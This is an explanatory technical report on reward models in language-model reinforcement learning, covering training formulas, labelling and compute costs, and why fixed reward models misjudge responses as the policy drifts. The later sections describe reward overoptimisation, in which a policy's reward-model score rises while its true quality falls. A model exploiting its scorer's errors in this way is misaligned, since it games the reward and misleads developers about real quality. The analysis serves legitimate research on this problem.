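# Fixed, domain-specific reward models in language-model training: what they cost and why they fail outside their training data

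## What a reward model is, and what it means for one to be fixed

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for better responses. Developers use one to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The language model, called the policy in this role, generates many responses, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely.

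A training run needs far more scores than people could supply, so a reward model learns from a smaller set of human judgements and produces the scores. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon et al., 2019) applied this method to summarisation, using two million sampled responses in training and about 60,000 human judgements. The method dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017), which used it on Atari games and simulated robots. A person compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to teach a simulated robot to do backflips.

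Developers commonly train a reward model once, for one kind of task, and leave it unchanged while the policy learns. The 2026 RLAR paper, which proposes an alternative, argues that such models cost a lot to train and generalise poorly to the unfamiliar responses that turn up during reinforcement learning.

### One training run

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They had 123,169 posts, each with a summary of 24 to 48 tokens written by the person who posted it (a token is a word or a piece of one). In one post, a nervous twenty-year-old who is about to cycle to the beach for a first date asks for tips.

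The team first fine-tuned a language model to imitate the human-written summaries, and used this supervised model as the starting policy. They then gathered several summaries of each post, from the starting policy, later policies and the post's author, and showed them in pairs to paid labellers, who picked the better one. A preference pair is two responses to one prompt, with a label for which is better. The team released 64,832 of these pairs. The labels are noisy. On a subset they checked, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

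To make the reward model, the team took the supervised model and added one linear layer, random at first, that outputs a single number. They fitted it to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning pairwise contests into a ranking. If the two responses score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first is

P(1 preferred to 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

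Christiano and colleagues liken this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win. Training adjusts the network to make the observed labels probable, which means minimising, on average over the pairs,

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the network scores two summaries of the beach post at 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the network predicts a 73% chance that the labeller prefers the first. If the labeller did prefer it, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeller preferred the second, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the gap in the opposite direction, about 2.7 times as strongly.

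The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same 73%, as Lambert points out in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Stiennon and colleagues therefore shifted the scale so that the human-written summaries averaged zero. The loss compares only responses that appear in the data. The network still scores other kinds of response, but those scores depend on how it happens to extrapolate. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this misgeneralisation, where a flexible function trained on limited feedback gives inaccurate rewards on inputs absent from training.

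The formula also implies that labellers almost never choose the worse response when the gap is large, but people make mistakes at a fairly steady rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers were random.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the recipe from summaries to general requests and produced InstructGPT, the best-known early example. Their labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which gave between six and 36 pairs. Because pairs from the same prompt are so similar, the reward model overfitted when the team shuffled all the pairs together, so they kept each prompt's pairs in a single batch and averaged the loss over them. They trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts and used another 31,000, without labels, for the reinforcement learning.

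### What reinforcement learning does with the score

In the last stage, the policy generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm uses the score to update the policy's weights. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the two algorithms that dominate the literature, trains a second network, the critic, to predict the score that the policy can expect. PPO makes a response more likely if it scores above the prediction and less likely if it scores below. A clipping rule limits how much any one update can gain from shifting a response's probability.

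*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which drops the critic. The policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage, the number that drives the update, is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Four responses that score 1.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.41, so their advantages are roughly +1.7, −0.2, −0.7 and −0.7.

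*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the policy learns nothing from a group whose scores are all equal, as often happens when a program marks answers right or wrong. A reward model's scores are rarely exactly equal. Because GRPO divides by the spread of a group's scores, scores a hundred times closer together would produce practically the same advantages. A reward model's small mistakes in ranking near-identical responses can therefore move the policy as much as its large, well-founded distinctions do.

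Most recipes add a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In the version that Ziegler and colleagues and Stiennon and colleagues used, the quantity the policy maximises is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is the prompt, y the response, r the reward model's score, π the current policy, π_ref the starting policy, and β a constant that sets the strength of the penalty. If the current policy is 20 times as likely as the starting one to write a certain response, the logarithm is 3.0, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.3 from its score. The average of this logarithm over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved, in units called nats. The whole objective, then, is the average score minus β times the KL divergence.

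Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and to keep outputs close to those the reward model was trained on. The second purpose implies that the score is reliable only near the reward model's training data. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy moves, so it is the same for a move towards better summaries as for an equally long move towards text that the reward model overrates. A policy can therefore still end up overoptimised, with its score rising while the real quality falls.

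### Other scorers

Preferences work well for training a reward model to score summaries, but a reward model that scores ten-line algebra solutions can also learn from other kinds of feedback, each with its own name in the field.

An *outcome reward model* learns from individual solutions labelled right or wrong, so it needs no pairs, and it estimates the probability that the final answer is correct. Since the label depends only on the answer, a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning counts as a good example. A *process reward model* scores each line of a solution, which requires a label for each line. Human annotators can mark lines as correct, neutral or incorrect. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) also describes an automatic substitute, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given line and the line is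 labelled by how often those attempts reach the right answer. Lambert observes that some authors call any model that predicts right or wrong an outcome reward model.

A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes a judgement, from which the developer reads a score or a verdict. It may be a general-purpose model with instructions for judging, or one trained specifically to judge. Nobody has fitted the general-purpose model to labels from the task, so it is much harder to say what counts as its training data for this report's purposes.

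A *checker* is an ordinary program that compares the final answer with a known one, or runs code against unit tests, and usually returns 1 or 0. It has no training data, so it can't fail from being used outside that data, but it can still make mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer in an unexpected format.

### What "fixed" and "domain-specific" mean

A reward model is *fixed*, or static, if its weights do not change while the policy trains against it. The first reward models of this family were updated during training, as Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour and refitting the model. When they used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless volleys. They concluded that human feedback has to be "intertwined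 with RL learning rather than provided statically."

Ziegler and colleagues made the same comparison with language models. In their offline version, all the labels were for text from the starting model, and the reward model never changed. In their online version, labellers kept judging text from the current policy, and the team retrained the reward model 19 times during the run. For Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the online policy 71% of the time. For two simpler tasks, continuing a text in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style, the offline version did equally well with a simpler setup, so the earliest evidence on whether fixing the reward model hurts was mixed.

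Practice often falls between keeping one reward model fixed throughout training and updating it continually. The InstructGPT team kept the reward model fixed within each run but, to some extent, collected new comparisons and trained a new reward model between runs. Most of their comparisons came from the supervised policies.

*Domain-specific* means that the training labels come from one kind of task, such as Reddit summaries or competition mathematics. This is separate from whether the reward model is fixed. InstructGPT's reward model was fixed but broad. Labellers classified 46% of its prompts as open-ended writing, 12% as open questions and 11% as brainstorming, and the rest ranged from chat to summarisation. A narrow reward model could equally be updated every week. Evidence against narrowness is therefore not evidence against fixing the weights, although the complaint implicitly combines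 the two.

### Three kinds of shift

Responses are *on-policy* if the current version of the policy generated them. A prompt or response is *out of distribution* if it is unlike the reward model's training data. The phrase covers three situations with different causes.

Prompts can differ from those in the training data even when the task is the same. For example, a reward model trained on posts about relationships might have to score responses to a post about car repair. Developers can prepare for this by collecting more varied prompts, and can test for it by keeping some out of training.

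A reward model can face unfamiliar responses even when the prompts are exactly those from the preference data, because after thousands of updates the policy writes text that the starting policy would hardly ever have written. Ziegler and colleagues warned that a reward model trained on the starting policy's samples would then "suffer a large distributional shift." Reinforcement learning causes this shift by changing the policy as intended. A test set of the starting policy's responses cannot reveal the shift, because the new responses do not exist until training is under way.

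The task domain can change, as when a reward model trained on summaries has to score code, or one trained on school mathematics has to score proofs. How much accuracy suffers depends on how different the tasks are. Stiennon and colleagues had their Reddit-trained policy summarise news articles without further training, and its summaries came close in quality to the human-written references. This is encouraging, but both tasks involved summarising English text, and the experiment tested the finished policy more directly than the reward model used to train it.

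The people whose preferences a reward model predicts can also change. In an InstructGPT experiment, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers whose data they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of a held-out group with 69.6%. This drop of 2.8 points is small compared with how much disagreement between people already limits accuracy.

### Where learned reward models stand in late 2026

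Reinforcement learning has grown enormously since InstructGPT, and much of that growth does not depend on preference models. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes training across about a million environments and judges that reinforcement learning now uses more compute than pretraining. An environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a desktop, in which a program can inspect the result. *UI-Mate* (2026), on agents that operate graphical interfaces, requires each task to have a starting state, a reference state in which the task is complete, and a checker that returns 0 on the first and 1 on the second. A checker can meet this requirement and still not match the task's instruction, so the developers added a separate stage to find and fix these errors.

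*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that checkers give the same score every time, need almost no compute, and are hard to game when they check what the developer wants. It recommends making tasks checkable whenever possible and keeping learned reward models for qualities such as helpfulness, which no program can verify.

Developers sometimes use a model as the verifier even for questions with definite answers. The report on the open model *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, and a generative reward model, trained on preference pairs, for tasks with no checkable answer. For science and mathematics questions, however, the team used a model to verify answers. Over 450 training steps, it beat a standard answer-matching program by 2.0% on average, presumably because correct answers come in more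 forms than the program's rules cover.

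## What a reward model costs to build, run and replace

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes fixed, domain-specific reward models as "often costly to train". The costs are labels, computing time to fit a network to them, computing time to score responses during reinforcement learning, and repeating all this when the policy or the task changes. These four costs differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

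### The price of a comparison

Crowd workers are the cheapest human labellers. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, $18 an hour. For $1,000 they got 2,000 rankings of response pairs and 4,000 ratings of single responses. Each judgement cost about 17 cents and, if the whole sum went on wages, took about 33 seconds. Four workers judged each item, so labelling a pair cost about 67 cents. *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) reports a cost of $720 for 2,000 comparisons from the same marketplace.

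*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) bases its estimate on Google Cloud's list price for human labelling, about 11 cents per 50 words. Comparing two summaries of a Reddit post means reading 304 words, which costs 67 cents. The estimate leaves out the cost of training labellers and any premium for expertise. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports 6.3 yuan for three annotators to label one pair, and about 150 yuan for a prompt with nine responses. Lambert puts the 2026 price at $1 or more for one piece of preference data, and sometimes above $10 per prompt.

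Language models charge far less for the same work.

| Source | Human label | Label from a model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 per pair | $0.06 per pair (GPT-4) | 11 |
| *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* | $0.36 per pair | $0.002 per pair (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 180 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥150 per prompt | ¥0.32 per prompt (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 470 |
| Lambert | $1 to over $10 | under $0.01 | over 100 |

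Human preference labels for a large commercial project cost millions of dollars. *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) repeats an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on labels for Llama 2, covering more than a million comparisons. The estimate comes from a newsletter, not from Meta. It works out to a few dollars per comparison, well within Lambert's range.

### Paying for agreement

Each paid label is noisy. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and agreement is often lower. In *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, people agreed with each other on 69% of Reddit summaries and 70% of general requests for help. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), three students each judged 400 pairs as a win, a tie or a loss. GPT-4 agreed with individual students 59.7% of the time, and the students agreed with one another at similar rates.

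Developers can get more accurate labels by paying several people to judge each pair of responses. Suppose each annotator independently picks the better response with probability p. Two annotators then agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², so 70% agreement corresponds to a p of about 0.82. The majority of three annotators is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), or about 0.91. Tripling the spending halves the error rate, from 18% to 9%. The real gain is smaller, because annotators tend to misjudge the same hard pairs, and in some pairs neither response is better.

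Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report much higher consistency, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. To achieve this, they collected three to five judgements per pair, kept the three that agreed best and discarded the rest, along with any pairs where even those three differed widely.

### What experts add to the bill

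Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference dataset has 40,476 samples, and more than half of them needed specialist annotators. Annotators for science questions needed a relevant degree, those for code needed experience as software engineers, and those for the 13 non-English languages had to be fluent. Over 6,400 people took part. They could search the web but not use language models, and they wrote a sentence or two to justify each choice.

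At three judgements per sample, the dataset contains at least 121,000 judgements. At Lambert's prices of $1 to $10 each, they would cost about $121,000 to $1.2 million. The lower estimate looks optimistic, because an average sample has some 6,000 characters of conversation and responses, or about 1,000 words, and a single non-expert reading of it would cost $2.20 at Google's 2023 rate.

Expert annotators' labels reflect only the criteria in their instructions. When Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the code samples alone, it picked the correct program in 54.8% of the coding pairs in the JudgeBench test, where guessing gets 50%. They suspect the cause was their guidelines, which told annotators to weigh comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench scores only correctness. Labelling every step of a solution multiplies the work further. For example, the mathematics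 dataset PRM800K contains 800,000 step labels.

### Training compute

By a standard rule, training a network takes six operations per parameter per token. The forward pass takes two, since each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, which works out the corrections to the weights, takes about four.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, provide a demanding case to apply it to. They trained eight reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, on 26 million preference pairs. Assuming 1,000 tokens per response, one pass through the data with the largest model needs

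tokens = 26 × 10⁶ pairs × 2 responses × 1,000 = 5.2 × 10¹⁰

operations = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (5.2 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹

time = (2.5 × 10²¹) / (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) ≈ 6.2 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 1,700 GPU-hours

The speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second is about 40% of the theoretical peak of an H800, the Nvidia chip the team used. On the team's 64 chips, the run would take a little over a day and cost about $8,700 at an assumed $5 per GPU-hour. Human labels for the same 26 million pairs, at 67 cents each, would cost $17 million, or 2,000 times as much.

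Each pair takes about a quarter of a second of GPU time, which costs 0.03 cents, less than the cheapest label from a model. Compute also costs far less than labels for an expert dataset of ordinary size. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on HelpSteer3-Preference, as Wang and colleagues did, should take about 26 GPU-hours, or $130, while the labels cost at least $121,000.

These estimates leave out failed runs and searches for good settings, which can multiply the total by ten or more. They also treat the base model as free, since developers usually start from one that someone else has pretrained. Longer responses, such as the up to 16,000 tokens that Liu and colleagues allowed, would raise the cost in proportion. These additions would still fall far short of closing a thousandfold gap. A reward model is costly to train only if the price of human labels counts as part of training.

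### How Skywork-Reward-V2 got 26 million pairs

Liu and colleagues avoided the $17 million cost by having people produce only a small fraction of the labels. They gathered 40 million existing pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written at least part of the text in over 99% of the pairs, and the existing labels varied widely in quality.

The first stage covered about a million pairs in eight rounds. For each pair, language models wrote notes on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, what qualities a user would want, and how to judge that pair. Human annotators checked and labelled some pairs using the notes, search engines and language models, but made the final decision themselves. These pairs formed the "gold" set. Language models labelled a larger "silver" set.

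In each round the team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and searched the unlabelled pool for pairs like those it had trouble with. If the reward model gave the human choice a probability of p, the number of similar pairs to fetch was

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and k = ⌈8(1 − p)⌉ if p > 0.5

where the brackets mean rounding up. A mistake brought in eight similar pairs, and a correct answer with 90% confidence brought in one. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, with up to eight similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples, and the team combined their votes.

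The second stage needed no human labelling. A pair could keep its existing label if the best reward model from the first stage agreed with it, and language models judged the remaining pairs. The team also trained a separate reward model on the human-verified labels alone, and kept pairs whose labels agreed with that model and with either the language models or the first reward model. About 5 million pairs passed this check without any new labelling. People who inspected a sample agreed with 86% of the labels that the two reward models had kept, and with 92% of the labels that the team had reversed because the models disagreed with them.

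Fewer than 20 annotators did the human labelling over about nine months. Each label took between ten seconds and five minutes and cost 10 to 70 cents. At 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week, they would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels, at a total cost of between $8,000 and $82,000. The cost would be higher if it included the unpaid labelling that some authors did. The paper itself gives only a loose upper limit of 500,000 human-verified pairs.

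Liu and colleagues also sketch a $50,000 budget for other developers, assuming 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for a model's label guided by human examples, and 1 cent per pair for the second stage. One version spends everything on 100,000 human labels. The other includes 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided ones and several million second-stage pairs, but the first two items alone use up the $50,000. At a cent each, the roughly 39 million pairs in Skywork's own second stage would have cost $390,000, several times as much as the human labels. They probably cost much less, since a pair that needs only a pass through an 8-billion-parameter reward model costs about a hundredth of a cent. Few developers need that many pairs, as 290,000 curated ones were enough to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

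For anyone setting a budget, the team's most useful result comes from its tests of the first round, which started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0. Filtering new data with language models alone added 0.1 points. Annotators added 0.4 when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, 1.1 when they also had the notes, and 3.2 when they had the notes, search engines and language models. Quick human labels improved the score little more than machine labels did, and most of the gain came from giving people the time and tools to check.

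### What labels from models save, and the biases they bring

Feedback from models saves money, and Lambert advises beginners to try it first and bring in people as a project grows. But a model's mistakes are systematic, so they don't cancel out over thousands of pairs as annotators' random mistakes partly do. If a labelling model consistently favours a certain kind of answer, the reward model learns that preference and then rewards the policy for producing such answers.

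The best-known case is self-preference. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 favours its own responses and those of models trained to write like it. A developer who uses GPT-4 to label such a model's responses will therefore tend to reward traits the model already has. OpenAI's terms of use can also restrict the commercial use of datasets with GPT-4's labels.

Models can also get the substance wrong. In *HRLAIF*, GPT-3.5 Turbo's basic labels for mathematics problems were 55.55% accurate, barely better than chance. Labelling in several stages raised this to 80% and cost only ¥0.03 more per prompt. Such errors are now a weaker argument against model labels, because by 2025 Liu and colleagues had found strong models more efficient and reliable at judging mathematics and code than their human annotators, many of whom were not experts in those fields.

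Matters of taste are harder. Liu and colleagues relabelled their gold set in several ways and measured how often the new labels matched the originals:

| Who labelled | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

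The comparison is slightly unfair to people working alone, because the original annotators had language models to help them. It still suggests that using a modest number of human labels as examples removes much of the error from cheap labels. The team also found that different models had strong biases of their own, which is a reason to pool votes from several, although pooling doesn't correct a bias they all share.

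### Two cheap reward models

A reward model can also be small. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) starts from ModernBERT, a language model that reads text in both directions and fills in missing words. The input contains an instruction, two responses and a sentence ending in a blank, which the model fills with 0 or 1 to indicate the better response. Pan trained separate models for chat, reasoning and safety, in sizes of 150 million and 400 million parameters. By the 6-operation rule, training the 400-million-parameter reward model for reasoning on its 54,600 pairs takes about 11 minutes on one GPU.

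On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the 400-million-parameter specialists averaged 86.4%, against 91.0% for a model with 70 billion parameters. The reasoning specialist slightly beat the large model, 91.2% to 90.6%, but the chat specialist trailed it, 78.8% to 89.7%. A single small model trained on all three domains averaged only 75.6%, below even the 150-million-parameter specialists. Models this small therefore need to specialize to score well, and a developer who wants broader coverage has to pay for a larger network.

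Pan's results probably overstate how well the small models perform, because the models are given both responses at once, which the official test does not allow. Pan acknowledges that this makes the comparison uneven. Wang and colleagues also note that correct and incorrect mathematics answers in RewardBench often differ in format, so a model can score well there without evaluating the mathematics. Comparing responses in pairs also makes the small models awkward to use in reinforcement learning, since ranking eight responses takes up to 28 comparisons instead of eight separate scores.

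IntelliReward, the reward model in *IntelliAsk* (Sharma, Vats and colleagues, 2026), took little data and compute to build. It scores questions that a peer reviewer might ask about a research paper, with a yes or no on three points: whether answering takes real thought, whether the question cites evidence from the paper, and whether it concerns the paper's actual content. The training and test data together contain 572 labelled questions on 300 papers. *IntelliAsk* froze the weights of gpt-oss-20b, an open language model, and trained only a small network on top of it for each of the three points. Training took under 30 minutes on one GPU.

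IntelliReward matched the experts' labels 72% of the time on average, compared with 53% for GPT-5, which had no training on the task. The test set is small, but a 19-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Policies trained against IntelliReward also improved. Expert judges gave the larger policy's questions 0.66 out of 3, just above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.60 but below the human reviewers' 1.57.

The largest input was expert time, which does not appear in any accounts because the annotators were the authors, who worked unpaid. They had to read each paper in full, including figures and equations. If each paper took an hour, annotation took 300 hours, compared with half an hour of computing.

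### Scoring during reinforcement learning

Scoring a response takes only a forward pass, which uses 2 operations per parameter per token. At the speed assumed above, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scores a 1,000-token response in about 0.04 seconds. Scoring two million such responses, the number in Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, would take about 22 GPU-hours.

Training the policy takes more compute than running the reward model. If the two models are the same size, each token takes 2 operations per parameter to generate, 2 for the starting policy to compute the KL penalty, and 6 for the update. Scoring with the reward model adds 2 to these 10, an increase of a fifth. It adds less than a fifth to the running time, because the reward model processes a whole response at once while the policy generates one token at a time.

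A generative reward model loses that advantage because it has to write out its judgement. Wang and colleagues say it is over 100 times as expensive to run as an ordinary reward model, and consider it much less practical for reinforcement learning. The ratio is this high because writing tokens is slow. A model that reads 1,000 tokens and writes 500 performs only about 50% more operations than one that only reads the 1,000. Their best generative model scored 84.2% on RM-Bench, a test built around subtle errors and misleading style, compared with 82.4% for their best ordinary model. Averaging 32 judgements per response raised the generative model's score to 85.5%, but multiplied its running cost by another 32.

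Pan also distinguishes one-off from recurring costs. A large reward model is a one-off cost if it is used only to train a policy. Some systems, however, also use one to choose among several candidate answers to each user request, and that cost recurs for as long as the service runs. Cutting the compute per score a hundredfold, as Pan's models do, matters most in these systems.

### Paying again

Building a reward model is a one-off expense only if the model stays fixed. Refitting the network is a small part of the cost of replacing it. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 80,000 new pairs takes about five GPU-hours, so even 19 refits, as many as Ziegler and colleagues made in one run, would take about 100 GPU-hours. DeepSeek nevertheless listed the extra resources needed for retraining among its reasons for not using neural reward models to train its R1-Zero reasoning model.

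New human labels cost money and, above all, take time. At the pace of Liu and colleagues' annotators, 80,000 comparisons would take 27 to 40 weeks, and the policy that produced the responses would have been replaced long before then. A bigger workforce is faster but doesn't remove the delay. Wang and colleagues had thousands of annotators, but their dataset, released in March 2025, contained responses from models that were popular in August 2024. Changing vendors can also change the labels. Annotators from one of Wang and colleagues' two vendors gave strong preferences much more often than those from the other, possibly because the vendors trained them differently, although the prompts also differed.

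Fresh labels also need fresh responses, and most of the prices above exclude the cost of generating them. Liu and colleagues first tried generating new responses to their prompts, but could not afford to do it at scale and reused the existing ones. Their 26 million pairs were cheap partly because other people had already paid to produce the text.

Using a model to label comparisons removes most of the waiting. At the prices in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, 50,000 comparisons cost $100, so a developer could afford to relabel the policy's output every day. A developer can also save money by using an existing reward model. Liu and colleagues released theirs, and Feng and colleagues propose a system that searches the internet for suitable reward models and writes its own checkers. Neither approach helps much with a task like judging reviewers' questions, where no ready-made reward model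 exists and GPT-5 agrees with the experts barely half the time. For such a task, experts have to do more reading whenever there is a new kind of paper or a new standard for a good question.

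## Why the score becomes less accurate as the policy changes

A new reward model is worth training only if the old one stops scoring accurately. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a short derivation of why that can happen as the policy changes.

### Two best fits for one network

Write L(θ; π) for the average Bradley–Terry loss of a reward model with weights θ, on pairs of responses that policy π wrote and people labelled. Developers usually collect the pairs from the starting policy, π_start. With unlimited data of this kind, training the reward model finds

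θ° = the θ that minimises L(θ; π_start)

After some updates the policy has become π_now, and the algorithm needs accurate scores for the responses that π_now writes. The best weights for that are

θ* = the θ that minimises L(θ; π_now)

Since θ* is by definition the best choice for the new responses,

L(θ°; π_now) ≥ L(θ*; π_now)

The two sides are certain to be equal only while π_now is the same as π_start, normally at the first update. After that, the fixed reward model generally does worse than the same network could with other weights. More labels of the original kind bring the estimate closer to θ°, which is the wrong target. Statisticians call an estimator inconsistent if it misses its target even with unlimited data. Ackermann and colleagues call both the reward model and the policy updates computed from its scores inconsistent, which means that training may never reach the best available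 policy, however long it runs.

This argument holds only if no setting of the weights reproduces the labellers' preferences everywhere. If one did, it would minimise the loss on any policy's responses, and θ° and θ* would be the same. When no setting does, every setting makes errors somewhere, and training favours accuracy on responses like those in the training data. Ackermann and colleagues attribute overoptimisation to the combination of model misspecification, where no setting of the model matches the truth, and covariate shift, where the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels does not.

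The inequality does not show how large the gap is. Ackermann and colleagues give an upper bound on the gap that stays above zero however much data there is, but this bound only allows for a lasting error and does not prove there is one. A higher loss also does not necessarily mean wrong rankings. How much accuracy the score loses depends on the case.

### A scorer that learned that longer is better

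Suppose that the quality of a response depends only on its length, L words:

q(L) = 1 − ((L − 200) / 200)²

Quality peaks at 1 for 200 words and falls to 0 at 400. The starting policy writes between 50 and 150 words, and the reward model can represent only straight lines. The least-squares fit to lengths spread evenly over that range is

r(L) = 0.229 + 0.005 L

Fitting preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss gives practically the same slope. On the data used to fit it, the line is never off by more than 0.042, accounts for 98% of the variation in quality, and ranks every pair correctly because score and quality both rise with length. Testing it on new responses of 50 to 150 words would reveal no problem.

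At 400 words the line predicts 2.2, but the true value is 0. Between 250 and 400 words it ranks every pair of responses in the wrong order. For example, it implies a 68% chance that a labeller prefers a 400-word response to a 250-word one, when the true chance is 28%.

If reinforcement learning gradually lengthens the responses, the averages change as follows:

| Lengths the policy writes | Average score | Average true quality | Pairs ranked correctly |
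|---|---|---|---|
| 50–150 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 100% |
| 100–200 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 100% |
| 125–225 | 1.10 | 0.96 | 88% |
| 150–250 | 1.23 | 0.98 | 50% |
| 200–300 | 1.48 | 0.92 | 0% |
| 300–400 | 1.98 | 0.42 | 0% |

The score is useful at first, even out of distribution, for responses up to 50 words longer than any in the data. By the time quality peaks, the score ranks responses no better than chance. After that, every increase in score lowers quality. Real runs can show a similar pattern. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports one in which a policy's rating by its own reward model rose from 1808 to 1972 while its gold rating fell from 803 to 502.

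Another million labels for responses of 50 to 150 words would leave the slope at 0.005, but labels for responses of 250 to 400 words would change it to −0.00625. In this example, θ° is the line with slope 0.005 and θ* is the line with slope −0.00625.

Straight lines are a crude approximation of a neural network, but they have some support. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) shows that simple feedforward networks with a common type of unit, the ReLU, become almost linear just outside the range of their training data. Reward models are transformers that take text rather than word counts as input, so the result applies to them only loosely.

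Ackermann and colleagues ran a small simulation with the same outcome. The policy chose points on a plane, the true reward was a bumpy surface, and the reward model was a network with four hidden units. The reward model's accuracy on pairs from the current policy soon dropped, and the true reward rose and then fell. Four units cannot represent that surface, so the assumption that the derivation needs holds by design. The simulation shows that the mechanism works, but not how strongly it affects a reward model with billions of weights.

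### Training selects the scorer's mistakes

In reinforcement learning, the reward model's scores determine which responses become common, so its errors affect which responses it has to score later. In ordinary distribution shift, the inputs change for reasons unrelated to the model's errors, as when a classifier trained on summer photographs has to label winter ones.

The standard objective with a KL penalty makes this exact. As *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) notes, the policy that maximises it is the starting policy reweighted exponentially by the score:

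π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

The score r is the sum of true quality q and error e. The weight is therefore exp(q/β) · exp(e/β), so a response gains as much from an error in its favour as from the same amount of real quality. If β is 0.1, then among responses that are equally good and equally likely at the start, one overrated by 0.3 ends up about 20 times as common as one scored correctly, and one underrated by 0.3 ends up about one-twentieth as common. The underrated responses mostly disappear, so they cannot offset the overrated ones in the average.

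The simplest case is to draw N responses and keep the one with the highest score. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the winner's expected overestimate, when all the responses are equally good, as the standard deviation of the scorer's errors times the expected maximum of N standard normal variables. That maximum is about 1.4 for eight responses and 2.5 for a hundred. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner of eight is overrated by 0.7 on average, although the scorer is unbiased over all eight. Real differences in quality make the overestimate smaller, because the winner then leads partly because it is better. Economists call this overestimation the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the prize.

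Selecting the highest-scoring option can make the score less accurate even when the data cover every option. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026), which studies decisions in business and public policy, gives an example. A straight line is fitted to an outcome that climbs steadily to a peak and then drops to zero, using unlimited data spread evenly over the whole range. If the peak has height 1 and comes 99% of the way along, the line's typical error is only about 0.06. But the line is highest at the far end, so an optimiser chooses that point and gets 0 where the line predicts 0.995. The region where the line fails makes up only 1% of the data, but the optimiser always chooses from it. Checking the choice with a second line fitted to fresh data would not help, because the second line would be identical.

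Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for this effect in language models. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds, with five pretraining runs and five fine-tuning runs from each. The standard deviation of their accuracies on held-out summaries and dialogues was less than one percentage point. Yet when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, their picks differed more than half the time.

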